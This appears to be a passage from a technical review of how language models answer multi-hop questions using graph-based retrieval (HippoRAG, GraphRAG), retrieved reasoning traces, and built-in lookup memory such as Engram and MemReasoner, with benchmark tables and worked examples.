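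A vector that retrieves both passages for the *Jaws* question may well exist, but a network can reliably produce it only if its weights already encode who directed the film.

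## Stores that hold links or worked solutions

A store can hold links between facts as well as the facts. If a program links *Jaws* to Spielberg and Spielberg to Cincinnati in advance, a single search that starts at *Jaws* can follow the links to Cincinnati, even if the embedding model does not encode who directed the film. A store can also hold the results of longer reasoning, such as a summary of many passages or a worked solution to another problem. Links, summaries and worked solutions all move some of the reader's work to an earlier stage, but they differ in how much they leave.

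### Following links with a random walk

*HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that builds such links automatically. The system is named after the hippocampus, which, according to one theory of human memory, holds an index of connections between memories stored elsewhere in the brain.

To build the store, a language model reads each passage and writes its facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (*Jaws*, directed by, Steven Spielberg). The subjects and objects become points in a graph, and the relations become links between them. An embedding model adds a link between any two points with very similar names, so that "Spielberg" connects to "Steven Spielberg". For 11,656 passages from MuSiQue, this produced about 92,000 points and 107,000 triples.

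A language model picks out the names in a question, and the system finds the closest point in the graph for each name. An algorithm called Personalized PageRank then scores all the points by modeling a walker who starts at these matching points. At every step, the walker either returns to the start, with probability one half, or moves along a randomly chosen link. A point's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run.

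Suppose the graph contains only the path from *Jaws* to Spielberg to Cincinnati, with scores J, S and C. Half of the walker's steps restart at *Jaws*, and the other half follow a link. *Jaws* and Cincinnati each link only to Spielberg, so S = ½(J + C). From Spielberg the walker is equally likely to follow either link, so C = ¼S and J = ½ + ¼S. The solution is J = 0.583, S = 0.333 and C = 0.083. Cincinnati gets a score even though the question does not mention it.

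A passage's score is the sum of the scores of the points it mentions. In the five-passage store from the section on retrieving passages once, the walker can also go from *Jaws* to Peter Benchley or Martha's Vineyard, which lowers Spielberg's score to 0.116 and Cincinnati's to 0.029. If the language model extracts every fact correctly, the passages score as follows:

| Passage | Score |
|---|---|
| Peter Benchley, who wrote the novel *Jaws*, was born in New York City. | 0.75 |
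| Steven Spielberg was the director of *Jaws*. | 0.72 |
| The crew filmed *Jaws* on Martha's Vineyard. | 0.71 |
| Steven Spielberg was born in Cincinnati. | 0.14 |
| The director Sidney Lumet was born in Philadelphia. | 0 |

The birthplace passage ranks fourth, so a reader that receives three passages still won't see it. The advantage appears in a larger store. Word matching tied this passage with thousands of others about where someone was born, but here it ranks ahead of every birthplace passage about people with no close connection to the film.

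The walk doesn't use the meaning of the links, so Benchley gets the same score as Spielberg, and New York City the same as Cincinnati, although the question asks about the director. The reader therefore has to combine the two facts just as it does in ordinary RAG. In the notation of the first section, stored links raise p2, the chance of having the second fact, but c still depends on the reader. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues suggest letting the relations guide the walk as a future improvement.

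The walk should help most with questions that name two things and ask what connects them, a type Blum and colleagues analysed. An example is "Which Stanford professor works on the neuroscience of Alzheimer's?" Suppose 1,000 people link to Stanford, 1,000 link to Alzheimer's, and one person links to both. If the walker starts equally often from each end, that person's score is exactly twice anyone else's, because the walker arrives from both sides. A system that alternates reasoning with search might have to check the professors one by one. HippoRAG ranked the Stanford professor Thomas Südhof first, while neither IRCoT nor a single search with the ColBERTv2 retriever listed him in its top three. However, the HippoRAG paper reports only four questions of this kind, all built by hand.

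### Gains on multi-hop questions

For the main tests, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of the three standard benchmarks, with GPT-3.5 as the model that extracted triples and answered. The middle columns give the percentage of questions for which the top five passages included every needed one:

| Benchmark | All passages found, ColBERTv2 | All passages found, HippoRAG | Answer F1, ColBERTv2 | Answer F1, HippoRAG |
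|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 16.1 | 22.4 | 26.4 | 29.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 37.1 | 75.7 | 43.3 | 59.5 |
| HotpotQA | 59.0 | 57.9 | 57.7 | 55.0 |

The large gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA probably overstates the benefit for ordinary questions, because many of the benchmark's questions come from Wikidata triples, and a graph of triples closely matches their structure. On MuSiQue, the gain in F1 was 3.4 points.

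HippoRAG searches only once, so it is much cheaper to run than IRCoT. Retrieval for 1,000 questions cost about $0.10 and took three minutes, compared with $1 to $3 and 20 to 40 minutes for IRCoT. Extracting triples from 10,000 passages cost $15, which the savings would cover after roughly 5,000 to 17,000 questions at those prices. The two systems scored about the same on MuSiQue, HippoRAG led by 14 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and IRCoT led by three on HotpotQA. IRCoT did best on all three when it used HippoRAG as its search tool, so stored links did not make stepwise search redundant.

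Better embedding models then erased much of HippoRAG's advantage. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From RAG to Memory*, compared it with NV-Embed-v2, an embedding model with seven billion weights, and introduced a revised system, HippoRAG 2. The new version matches the whole question against the triples instead of using only the names in it, and a language model then discards irrelevant triples. Each passage also becomes a point in the graph, with links to the phrases it contains. These are F1 scores with Llama 3.3 70B as the reader:

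| Retrieval | Natural Questions | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 26.1 | 42.8 | 47.3 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 61.9 | 45.7 | 61.5 | 75.3 |
| GraphRAG | 46.9 | 38.5 | 58.6 | 68.6 |
| HippoRAG | 55.3 | 35.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 63.3 | 48.6 | 71.0 | 75.5 |

The original HippoRAG now trailed plain embedding search by 11 points on MuSiQue and 12 on HotpotQA. HippoRAG 2 beat embedding search on every set, but by only 2.9 points on MuSiQue and 0.2 on HotpotQA. The 7% improvement that the paper highlights is in finding the needed passages. The average gain in answer F1 on the three multi-hop sets is 4.2 points, mostly from 2WikiMultiHopQA. Of the changes in HippoRAG 2, matching the whole question mattered most. Switching back to matching names reduced the share of needed MuSiQue passages in the top five from 74.7% to 53.8%.

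Graph search has a clearer advantage when the links are reliable. In *GNN-RAG*, Mavromatis and Karypis (2024) searched Freebase, a human-curated database of facts, so the links contained no extraction errors. They trained a graph neural network, which scores each point by passing information along the links. Its results included a correct answer for 88.5% of two-hop questions, compared with 82.1% for a language model trained to propose which relations to follow. On one-hop questions the language model did better, with 87.1% against 82.4%. The researchers explain that a one-hop question depends mainly on matching its wording to the right relation, which suits a language model. The graph method Lin and colleagues tested on recent papers also had a larger lead over one-shot RAG on multi-hop questions than on single-hop ones.

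### What extraction and the walk lose

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues checked GPT-3.5's triples against 239 reference triples from 20 MuSiQue passages. About 68% of the model's triples were right, and they covered 55% of the reference set. Coverage was 66% on the ten shortest passages and 49% on the ten longest. In one case the model left out a song title that the question asked about, "Don't Let Me Wait Too Long", and in another it missed the years of the Mexican–American War.

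If the model captured each fact independently 55% of the time, both links of a two-hop chain would be present for 30% of questions. The actual loss is smaller, because another triple from the same passage may supply the connection. REBEL, an older extraction program, matched almost none of the reference triples. With REBEL's triples, HippoRAG still found 76.5% of the needed passages on 2WikiMultiHopQA, more than ColBERTv2's 68.2%. On MuSiQue, switching to REBEL's triples lowered HippoRAG's figure from 51.9% to 39.6%, below ColBERTv2's 49.2%.

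Of 100 HippoRAG errors examined on MuSiQue, 28% came from missing or wrong triples. Another 48% arose because the system kept only the names in the question. From "When was one internet browser's version of Windows 8 made accessible?", it kept only "Windows 8", so the walk could not start from anything about browsers or release dates. The remaining 24% were failures of the walk itself.

Matching whole questions to triples changed the mix of retrieval errors. In 100 cases where HippoRAG 2 missed at least one needed passage, the graph was rarely the cause. Only 2% had no phrase from the needed passages within one link of the starting points. In half of the cases, at least half of the starting phrases came from the needed passages, but the graph walk still did not rank all of those passages in the top five.

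Three- and four-hop questions made up 74% of these cases. The walk restarts at every other step on average, which helps explain this, because scores shrink quickly with distance from the start. The last point on a simple two-link path scores 0.083, and the last point on a three-link path scores 0.022. Many irrelevant points close to the start can outscore a point three links away.

### Summaries written in advance

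GraphRAG, introduced in *From Local to Global* (2024), also starts by extracting a graph of triples, but it stores summaries of the graph as well. According to *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025), an algorithm divides the graph into communities of closely connected points, and a language model summarises each small community from its most important points, links and claims. The model then summarises larger communities, using the smaller summaries when the original material is too long. At question time, a model rates how helpful the summaries are, and the system adds the best ones to the prompt until it is full.

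GraphRAG is meant for questions such as "What are the main themes in the dataset?", which no single passage can answer. In its first tests, it gave more comprehensive and varied answers than ordinary RAG. Summaries of the largest communities performed about as well as methods that summarise the source text again for every question, and used far fewer tokens.

Multi-hop questions usually ask for one specific fact, and a summary written before the question may omit it. In the comparison of F1 scores above, GraphRAG did worse than plain embedding search on all four sets. On Natural Questions it did worse than the reader with no retrieval. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues attribute this to the noise that model-written text adds to the store. GraphRAG beat NV-Embed-v2 only on LV-Eval, a set that replaces keywords to make recall from memory harder. It scored 11.2 against 9.8 on 124 questions, so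 the difference may be due to chance.

Summaries are also harder to keep up to date. HippoRAG can incorporate a new passage by adding links, but a system like GraphRAG has to summarise again when new text arrives.

### Ordinary documents for mathematics, science and code

Links and summaries organise facts, but a model may know every fact that a competition problem requires and still not find a solution. Arabzadeh and colleagues measured what ordinary documents contribute to such problems. They used 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, and 202 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. For each problem, the system put the three best-matching passages in the prompt. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

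| Passages from | AIME, GPT-5 | AIME, Gemini-2.5-Flash | Science, GPT-5 | Science, Gemini-2.5-Flash | Code, GPT-5 | Code, Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 86.7 | 53.3 | 83.8 | 77.3 | 57.4 | 45.1 |
| Mathematical web pages | 85.0 | 45.0 | 82.8 | 75.8 | 58.9 | 39.6 |
| Wikipedia | 88.3 | 56.7 | 84.3 | 80.3 | 59.9 | 46.5 |
| GitHub | 91.7 | 60.0 | 84.8 | 80.8 | 56.9 | 42.1 |
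| CompactDS | 88.3 | 58.3 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 60.9 | 45.4 |

CompactDS, the broad store that Lyu and colleagues built, contains more than 639 million documents. With a third model, gpt-oss-120B, included, searching CompactDS raised five of the nine scores, by up to five points, lowered three and left one unchanged. Arabzadeh and colleagues searched it through a service with an older embedding model than the one they used for the other stores, so a better search might have found more. Even so, size alone did not help much, since Wikipedia raised eight of the nine scores, by up to 3.4 points.

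Passages from the question site StackExchange lowered gpt-oss-120B's score on the science questions from 70.7% to 34.3%, and mathematical web pages lowered its score on code from 57.9% to 37.6%. Randomly chosen passages never lowered its score by more than five points, so a passage that resembles the problem without helping to solve it can evidently be worse than an irrelevant one.

Retrieval also lowered coding scores on average in Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The benchmark has 202 tasks about networks, such as finding a shortest path, which a model solves either by reasoning in text or by writing a program. The store for programs held descriptions and examples from a standard Python library for networks, while the store for text answers held common algorithms and worked examples in ordinary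 language. Retrieval improved text answers, by about 21% for Qwen2.5 models. Because the two stores held different material, these results do not show that retrieval suits text better than code in general.

Some task descriptions state the problem in graph theory terms, while others present it as a real-world story. Retrieval helped with programs mainly when the description named a classical problem. With a story, it could steer the model towards the wrong algorithm. The type of problem acts as a bridge entity here, because the story does not name it and the right algorithm is hard to find without it. For example, someone has to recognise that a story about delivery routes is a shortest-path problem before a search for the method can succeed.

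### Retrieving another model's solution attempts

Arabzadeh and colleagues instead built a store of reasoning from 59,000 problems, about 90% of them mathematical, and the thinking traces (long chains of thought) that Gemini-2-thinking, an older reasoning model, produced while working on them. Earlier systems stored reusable templates or graphs of reasoning steps and required a special procedure at question time, whereas this one uses ordinary RAG with a different store.

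They tried whole traces, which average 1,641 words, and segments of 512 tokens. A small model also rewrote every trace in three shorter forms: a list of steps, a statement of the key ideas, and a list of likely mistakes with ways to avoid them. All three rewrites together cost $64.74. As a further comparison, the system retrieved only the final outputs for the same problems. The AIME results are percentages of correct answers:

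| Text in the prompt | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.3 | 53.3 |
| Final outputs | 81.7 | 83.3 | 68.3 |
| Whole traces | 86.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Trace segments | 91.7 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Traces as steps | 91.7 | 81.7 | 73.3 |
| Traces as key ideas | 88.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Traces as mistakes to avoid | 93.3 | 81.7 | 76.7 |

Trace segments raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's score from 53.3% to 80.0%, or 16 more problems out of 60. No ordinary store added more than four problems for that model, so the gain probably isn't due to chance. GPT-5 rose from 86.7% to 91.7%, a gain of three problems, which is the same gain it got from GitHub pages.

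The best scores, 83.3% for Gemini and 93.3% for GPT-5, come from different rewrites, and the researchers identified the best rewrite for each model from scores on the test itself. Of the nine combinations of rewrite and model, only these two beat the plain segments, and six did worse. Rewriting helped smaller models more. On MATH, an easier set of competition problems, four open models with seven to 32 billion weights gained between 6.8 and 13.6 points from the lists of steps. Plain segments raised or lowered their scores by at most 2.5 points.

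Arabzadeh and colleagues say they averaged eight attempts per AIME problem, which should often give a fractional number of solved problems, but every reported score corresponds to a whole number out of 60. The scoring may therefore have been coarser than their description implies.

Part of Gemini's 27-point gain may come from the traces helping it finish within a limit on answer length, rather than making up for a lack of ability. Unless they specify otherwise, the researchers allowed a model up to 16,000 tokens per answer, and long mathematical reasoning can exceed that. In the one problem they examine in detail, all eight of Gemini's unaided attempts stopped in mid-sentence, as they would if they had hit the limit. However, Gemini's average cost per question across the three tests rose with rewritten traces, so the traces did not generally make its answers much shorter. A run with a higher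 limit would show whether the limit explains part of the gain.

The same problem shows that a retrieved trace may contribute little to the mathematics. Two sets of integers are cousins if they share no members and their members can be paired so that each pair differs by exactly 1. The task is to find the smallest set with exactly 4,040 cousins. With three retrieved notes on mistakes to avoid, Gemini solved it in seven of eight attempts. It found that k integers spaced two apart have k + 1 cousins, and that the counts for separate groups multiply. Since 4,040 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 101, the smallest set has 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 100 = 107 members.

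The shortened notes printed in the paper contain none of this. Their advice is to check claims on concrete examples and not to assume structure that the problem doesn't state. The model may have benefited from general advice about how to work, or just from a different prompt. The researchers found that random passages from the ordinary stores left Gemini's score at 53.3%. They didn't test traces of unrelated problems, which would show whether the match between the old problem and the new one matters.

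Gains on the other tests were much smaller. Trace segments added one to two points on the science questions and one to 3.5 on code, and the best rewrites added up to four points on either. The small gains may reflect a poor match between the questions and the store, which is mostly mathematical. Arabzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the method works in fields whose problems have little in common with those in the store. On code, final outputs raised Gemini's score from 45.1% to 56.4%, while trace segments raised it only to 48.0%, possibly because a finished program is easier to reuse than an account of how it was written.

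Overlap with the test problems probably doesn't explain the AIME gains. The researchers took their 59,000 problems from collections that predate the AIME problems, and they removed the 1.8% of entries that shared long word sequences with any test question.

### Whether a retrieved method replaces inference

A stored solution to a different problem does not contain the answer to the new one. The model reading it has to see how the old method applies and then carry out the new calculation, so recall may have replaced part of the inference but not all of it. If stored solutions replaced the hard part, weaker models should catch up with stronger ones. On AIME, the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash shrank from 33 points to 12 with trace segments, although the token limit may have exaggerated the original gap. The gap narrowed from 6.5 points to 5.5 on the science questions and widened from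 12.3 to 12.9 on code.

We can also describe the same result as reuse of inference that a model did earlier, so the quality of that inference matters. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 80.0% on AIME with segments that Gemini-2-thinking had written, but only 45.0%, below its unaided score, with traces that gpt-oss-120B had written for the same problems. The two descriptions are compatible because the answering model recalls a method that a model had to find earlier.

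The more of the reasoning a stored entry completes, the fewer questions it can help answer. A stored conclusion such as "The director of *Jaws* was born in Cincinnati" leaves the model almost nothing to do, but it answers only one question. A link between *Jaws* and Spielberg helps with every question whose path passes through it, but the model must choose the path and combine the facts. A stored method works for many problems with different numbers and names, but the model must recognise the type of problem and apply the method.

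A stored method would probably add little for questions that chain facts. A trace for the *Jaws* question would give a plan to find the director and then look up the birthplace, which current models can produce without help. They may lack the facts, but a trace from a question about another film would not contain them. Arabzadeh and colleagues did not test multi-hop factual questions, so this is a prediction. Stored plans might help more on BrowseComp questions, where the model has to decide which of several vague clues to search for first.

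## Lookup memory built into the network

Retrieved passages and stored solutions reach the network as text in the prompt, which it must process like any other text. A lookup table inside the network can instead add its contents directly to the hidden states. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one such table, Engram, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Peking University.

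### From a few words to a row of numbers

At every position in the text, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens. If each word is one token, the sequences at the end of "The director of *Jaws*" are "of *Jaws*" and "director of *Jaws*". A hash function, which is fixed arithmetic, turns each sequence into an arbitrary-looking number that picks a row in a large table. Different sequences can land on the same row, so Engram uses eight hash functions for each length, each with its own table. Two sequences that share a row in one table will rarely share one in the other seven.

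The network joins the 16 rows into one vector and multiplies it by two trained matrices, which gives a key k and a value v. It compares the key with the current hidden state h to compute a gate:

gate = σ(h · k / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in h, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The network first rescales h and k so that their entries have a typical size of 1, which makes the number inside the brackets √d times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. With 2,560 entries, a cosine of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.93 and a cosine of −0.05 gives 0.07, so slight agreement or disagreement with the context is enough to admit or block most of a row's contribution. After a small smoothing step, the network adds the gate times v to the hidden state.

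The row numbers depend only on the words, so a program can calculate them before the network starts computing. The program can keep the table in the computer's ordinary memory, which is far more plentiful than memory on AI chips, and fetch the rows while the first layer runs. In a test with a table of 100 billion parameters, this slowed a model of four billion parameters by 1.9% and one of eight billion by 2.8%.

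### How the table differs from a store of text

Training sets the table's rows along with the other weights, only to improve next-word prediction. The table is therefore parametric knowledge stored separately, and a model that uses it still answers closed-book. A row is a list of numbers with no record of the documents behind it, so nobody can read it as a sentence or cite it. *Jaws* and "the 1975 film about a shark" lead to different rows, whereas an embedding search might match both to the same passage. The rows also have to fit one model's hidden states, according to *TF-Engram* (2026), while a text store can serve any model.

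Editing is possible but indirect. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, changed facts by altering table rows and nothing else. For each fact, they first found the change in the table's output that made the model give the new answer across several phrasings. They then divided that change among the rows that those phrasings use, with a larger penalty for changing rows that many other texts share. Suppose that a phrasing uses two rows and needs a total change of δ. The method picks the changes u₁ and u₂ that minimise

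(u₁ + u₂ − δ)² + λ₁u₁² + λ₂u₂²

If the penalty is 0.1 for a rare sequence and 1 for a common one, the rare sequence's row takes 83% of the needed change and the common one's row takes 8%. On a standard editing test, the edited model gave the new answer to 99.5% of the original prompts and 97.0% of rephrased ones, compared with 67.1% of rephrased prompts for the best rival method. The score for leaving unrelated facts alone fell only from 86.8 to 85.2. With a text store, an editor can get the same result by rewriting one sentence.

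### A comparison at equal size

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The rest are spare parameters, which add capacity without adding computation. Cheng and colleagues trained a baseline with 72 such experts per layer, and a second model with 55 experts and a table of 5.7 billion parameters. Both have 26.7 billion parameters, use 3.8 billion of them per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. A third model has the same experts as the second but a table of 18.5 billion parameters. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

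| Test | Baseline | Table, same total size | Larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (often obscure people and works) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |

The lookup table added five points on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, but only 0.2 on PopQA, which tests recall. The recall gain was small partly because the models were kept the same size, which meant removing 17 experts per layer to make room for the table. Feed-forward blocks also store facts, so this removed some of the baseline's factual memory. The larger table, which displaced no further experts, raised both recall scores.

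The contrast between reasoning and recall is less sharp across the full set of tests. Scores rose most, by 7.5 points, on matching Chinese poems to descriptions, and by 4.7 points on a Chinese exam benchmark. They rose by 0.2 points on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. The 2.4-point gain on MATH is close to the 1.9-point gain on TriviaQA.

### Does the table make the network deeper?

Cheng and colleagues argue that a network without a lookup table spends its early layers rebuilding familiar names. They reproduce an analysis of the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" in which the vector at "Wales" represents a country in the first two layers, a title by the fourth, and Diana only in the sixth. If a table supplies the name at layer 2, more layers are left for other work, such as the second lookup in latent reasoning.

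Two experiments tested this explanation. The first converted the hidden states at every layer into next-word predictions, and the models with a table approached their final predictions in earlier layers. The second compared the hidden states of a model with the table and a baseline at the last token of names. Layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled roughly layer 12 of the baseline, out of 30 layers in each. This comparison covers only names, which the table should help with most, so it does not show that the network saves seven layers in general.

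If the table helps by sparing the early layers work, it should help less when placed later. In a 12-layer model, Cheng and colleagues found that a single table worked best at layer 2 and less well the deeper they placed it. The Alibaba team that develops the Qwen models did not find this pattern when it moved a similar table between layers (Qwen, 2026). The average score on nine benchmarks was 45.4 without a table, 47.9 with one at layer 2, and 47.4 with one at either layer 15 or layer 25. A table at layer 25 can't spare the first 24 layers any work, so most of the gain in Qwen's models must have another source, perhaps just the extra information.

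### Which facts the table holds

Cheng and colleagues also switched the table off in a trained model. Scores on factual tests fell to between 29% and 44% of their previous level, while scores on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt, stayed at 81% to 93%. TriviaQA kept 29%, which would leave it at about 15% correct, compared with 48.8% for the baseline that never had a table. Training had therefore put facts in the table that the network would otherwise have stored elsewhere. The test doesn't measure what the table contributes to reasoning, because Cheng and colleagues considered results on mixed tasks too noisy when a network loses a part it trained with.

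The design is now in much larger models. DeepSeek (2026) combined 196 billion parameters of Engram tables with a 552-billion-parameter network in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and trained it on 45 trillion tokens, about 170 times as many as in the matched comparison. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 51 billion parameters in its table and 125 billion elsewhere. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, set every row in both models' tables to zero. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

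| Test | DeepSeek, intact | DeepSeek, zeroed | Qwen, intact | Qwen, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 52.4 | 15.6 | 39.6 | 26.7 |
| TriviaQA | 82.8 | 68.4 | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| Natural Questions | 32.7 | 23.4 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exam questions) | 89.5 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 84.3 |

DeepSeek's model kept 83% of its TriviaQA score but only 30% of its PopQA score. The rest of a large, long-trained network apparently learns the better-known facts itself, so the table matters most for obscure ones.

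The gate values are consistent with this. For the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate was 0.035 at the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The model correctly answered Anthony Burgess, but when Chen and colleagues compressed the rows to about one bit per number, it answered Ellen Gilchrist. Compression lowered accuracy by 6.2 points on the quarter of PopQA questions with the least popular subjects and by 1.5 points on the quarter with the most popular.

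The kNN-LM's search usually failed to find rare words, but a hash function finds the row for an exact sequence of words however rare it is. The network can still make little use of that row. In DeepSeek's model, the row for "a good" had a strong effect in "key to a good holiday" and almost none in "there is a good and clear reason".

### How much of a network can be a table

To see whether lookup can replace computation, Cheng and colleagues moved spare parameters from experts to the table in steps, keeping total size and computation fixed. Loss, the logarithm of perplexity, was lowest with 20 to 25% of the spare parameters in the table. In the larger of two test models, it fell from 1.7248 with no table to 1.7109, which lowered perplexity from 5.61 to 5.53. With 60% in the table, the model was about as good as one with no table, and beyond that it got worse. DeepSeek's released model has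 about 27% in the table and Qwen's about 30%, both somewhat above the optimum.

Qwen repeated the experiment and also found the lowest loss with a 25% share for the table, but the benchmark gains did not reappear. The table below gives the change in points from a model with no table. In the last column, the team kept all the experts and added a table on top:

| Test | Cheng and colleagues, same size | Qwen, same size | Qwen, table added |
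|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | +5.0 | −0.2 | +4.2 |
| MATH | +2.4 | +0.5 | +4.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +2.2 | −1.1 | +4.8 |
| MMLU | +3.0 | −0.5 | +1.9 |
| CMMLU | +4.0 | +0.3 | +4.4 |

In Qwen's experiments, adding a table improved reasoning as well as knowledge, which supports that part of Cheng and colleagues' finding. Replacing experts with a table gave almost no benefit. Training length may explain why the results differ. Cheng and colleagues trained on about 69 tokens per parameter in use, compared with 300 in Qwen's experiments, and a table may give a briefly trained model facts and names that a longer-trained one learns anyway. The networks also differ in other ways, so nobody has yet isolated the cause.

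Enlarging the table did not keep improving reasoning. When Qwen made the added table ten times bigger, loss fell steadily from 1.553 to 1.526, but the MATH score fell from 37.4 to 35.3. The score on a Chinese exam benchmark rose from 71.8 to 74.9. In the kNN-LM results, too, better next-word prediction did not reliably lead to better answers.

Lookup can also interfere with reasoning. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, attached a lookup memory to two existing models and tested them on biology and chemistry problems. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on questions about laboratory protocols rose from 46% to 53%, but accuracy on a test of understanding molecules fell from 63% to 56%. The memory corrected some wrong answers but also caused errors on questions the model had answered correctly without it. Deciding for each input whether to use the memory avoided several of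 the losses, though most of the differences were only a few points.

### Why the table cannot follow a chain

A fixed address allows early fetching, but it also prevents the result of one lookup from choosing the next row. In "The director of *Jaws* was born in", the row for "of *Jaws*" may carry information about Spielberg, but the network cannot reach the row for "Steven Spielberg" because those words are not in the text. The birthplace has to come from the ordinary layers, or the model has to write the name first. The lookup "matches, it does not compose", according to *User as Engram* (2026), which writes personal facts into a small Engram model.

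That system still did better than retrieval on multi-hop questions about conversations, with an F1 of 0.253 against 0.115 for Mem0, which stores text. But it had stored each question with its answer, while the retrieval systems had stored only the passages containing the evidence. Its stored answers already combined the facts, as a sentence giving the birthplace of the director of *Jaws* would.

Writing out the steps gets around the limit, because each step adds words that lead to new rows. Cai and colleagues tested their edited facts on MQuAKE's multi-hop questions and, with a chain of thought, reached nearly three times the accuracy of the best rival method. Current models need the written steps. *ImplicitHop* (2026) found that three large open models with reasoning switched off answered only 37 to 64% of two-hop questions correctly from memory, although they had learned every fact involved.

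A table might still help with latent chains by finishing the first lookup sooner, which would leave more layers for the second. Neither Cheng and colleagues' matched comparison nor Qwen's included a closed-book test of chained facts, so this remains a prediction. The closest evidence is a variable-tracking test, in which a long text assigns a value to one variable, copies it to a second, then to a third, and so on. The model has to list every variable that holds the value. With equal training, the model with a table scored 89.0 and the baseline scored 77.0. The assignments appear only in the prompt, so the table can't have stored them, and the rest of the network must have followed them better. But the model can write the variables down one by one, so the test does not require latent reasoning.

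Some later versions drop the fixed address. According to Chen and colleagues, a design called Lngram derives its row numbers from the hidden states instead of the words. In principle, such a table could look up Spielberg as soon as the network has identified him, without the network writing his name. But a program could then no longer know in advance which rows the network would need.

### Two designs that can take a second step

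Zhao and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models to look facts up in a database instead of memorising them. The pretraining text contains database queries next to the facts, and the training objective leaves out the values that the database returns. Training therefore does little to make the weights store those values, and the model learns when to query the database and what to query for. Search-R1 also excludes retrieved passages from its objective, but it trains models that have already memorised a great deal.

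A model of this kind could answer the *Jaws* question with the same two lookups as a search loop, but it would still have to plan them and use the name from the first in the second. People can read and correct the database, unlike Engram's rows.

Das, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?*, built the chain into the memory itself. Their system, MemReasoner, turns every sentence of a text into a vector and adds information about the order of the sentences. Order matters if one sentence puts John in the bathroom and a later one sends him to the garden. The system then searches the memory with a vector for the question, adds a multiple of the result to that vector and searches again:

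new query = old query + α × result

It repeats this until the result stops changing or it reaches a fixed limit, then passes the last sentence it retrieved to a language model, which writes the answer. For the *Jaws* question, the first search should find the sentence about the film's director. Adding that sentence's vector should move the query closer to the sentence about Spielberg's birth. The loop of reasoning and search runs on vectors, without generating text between steps.

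Das and colleagues trained the system on two artificial tasks, one about people moving around and one about tracking variables, then tested it on longer texts with distractors and on answers that had not appeared in training. It learned to answer one-hop questions from the answers alone. For two-hop questions, it benefited from also being shown which sentences mattered, but showing it these for 1% of the training examples was enough. With that 1%, it generalised better in many of the tests than rival models shown the needed sentences for every example.

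MemReasoner can make a second lookup depend on the first, which Engram cannot do because its addresses are fixed. But MemReasoner learned this on one type of question at a time, from short sentences that follow a few patterns. Its memory also holds only the text it is given, so it combines facts from that text and does not replace a store of general knowledge.
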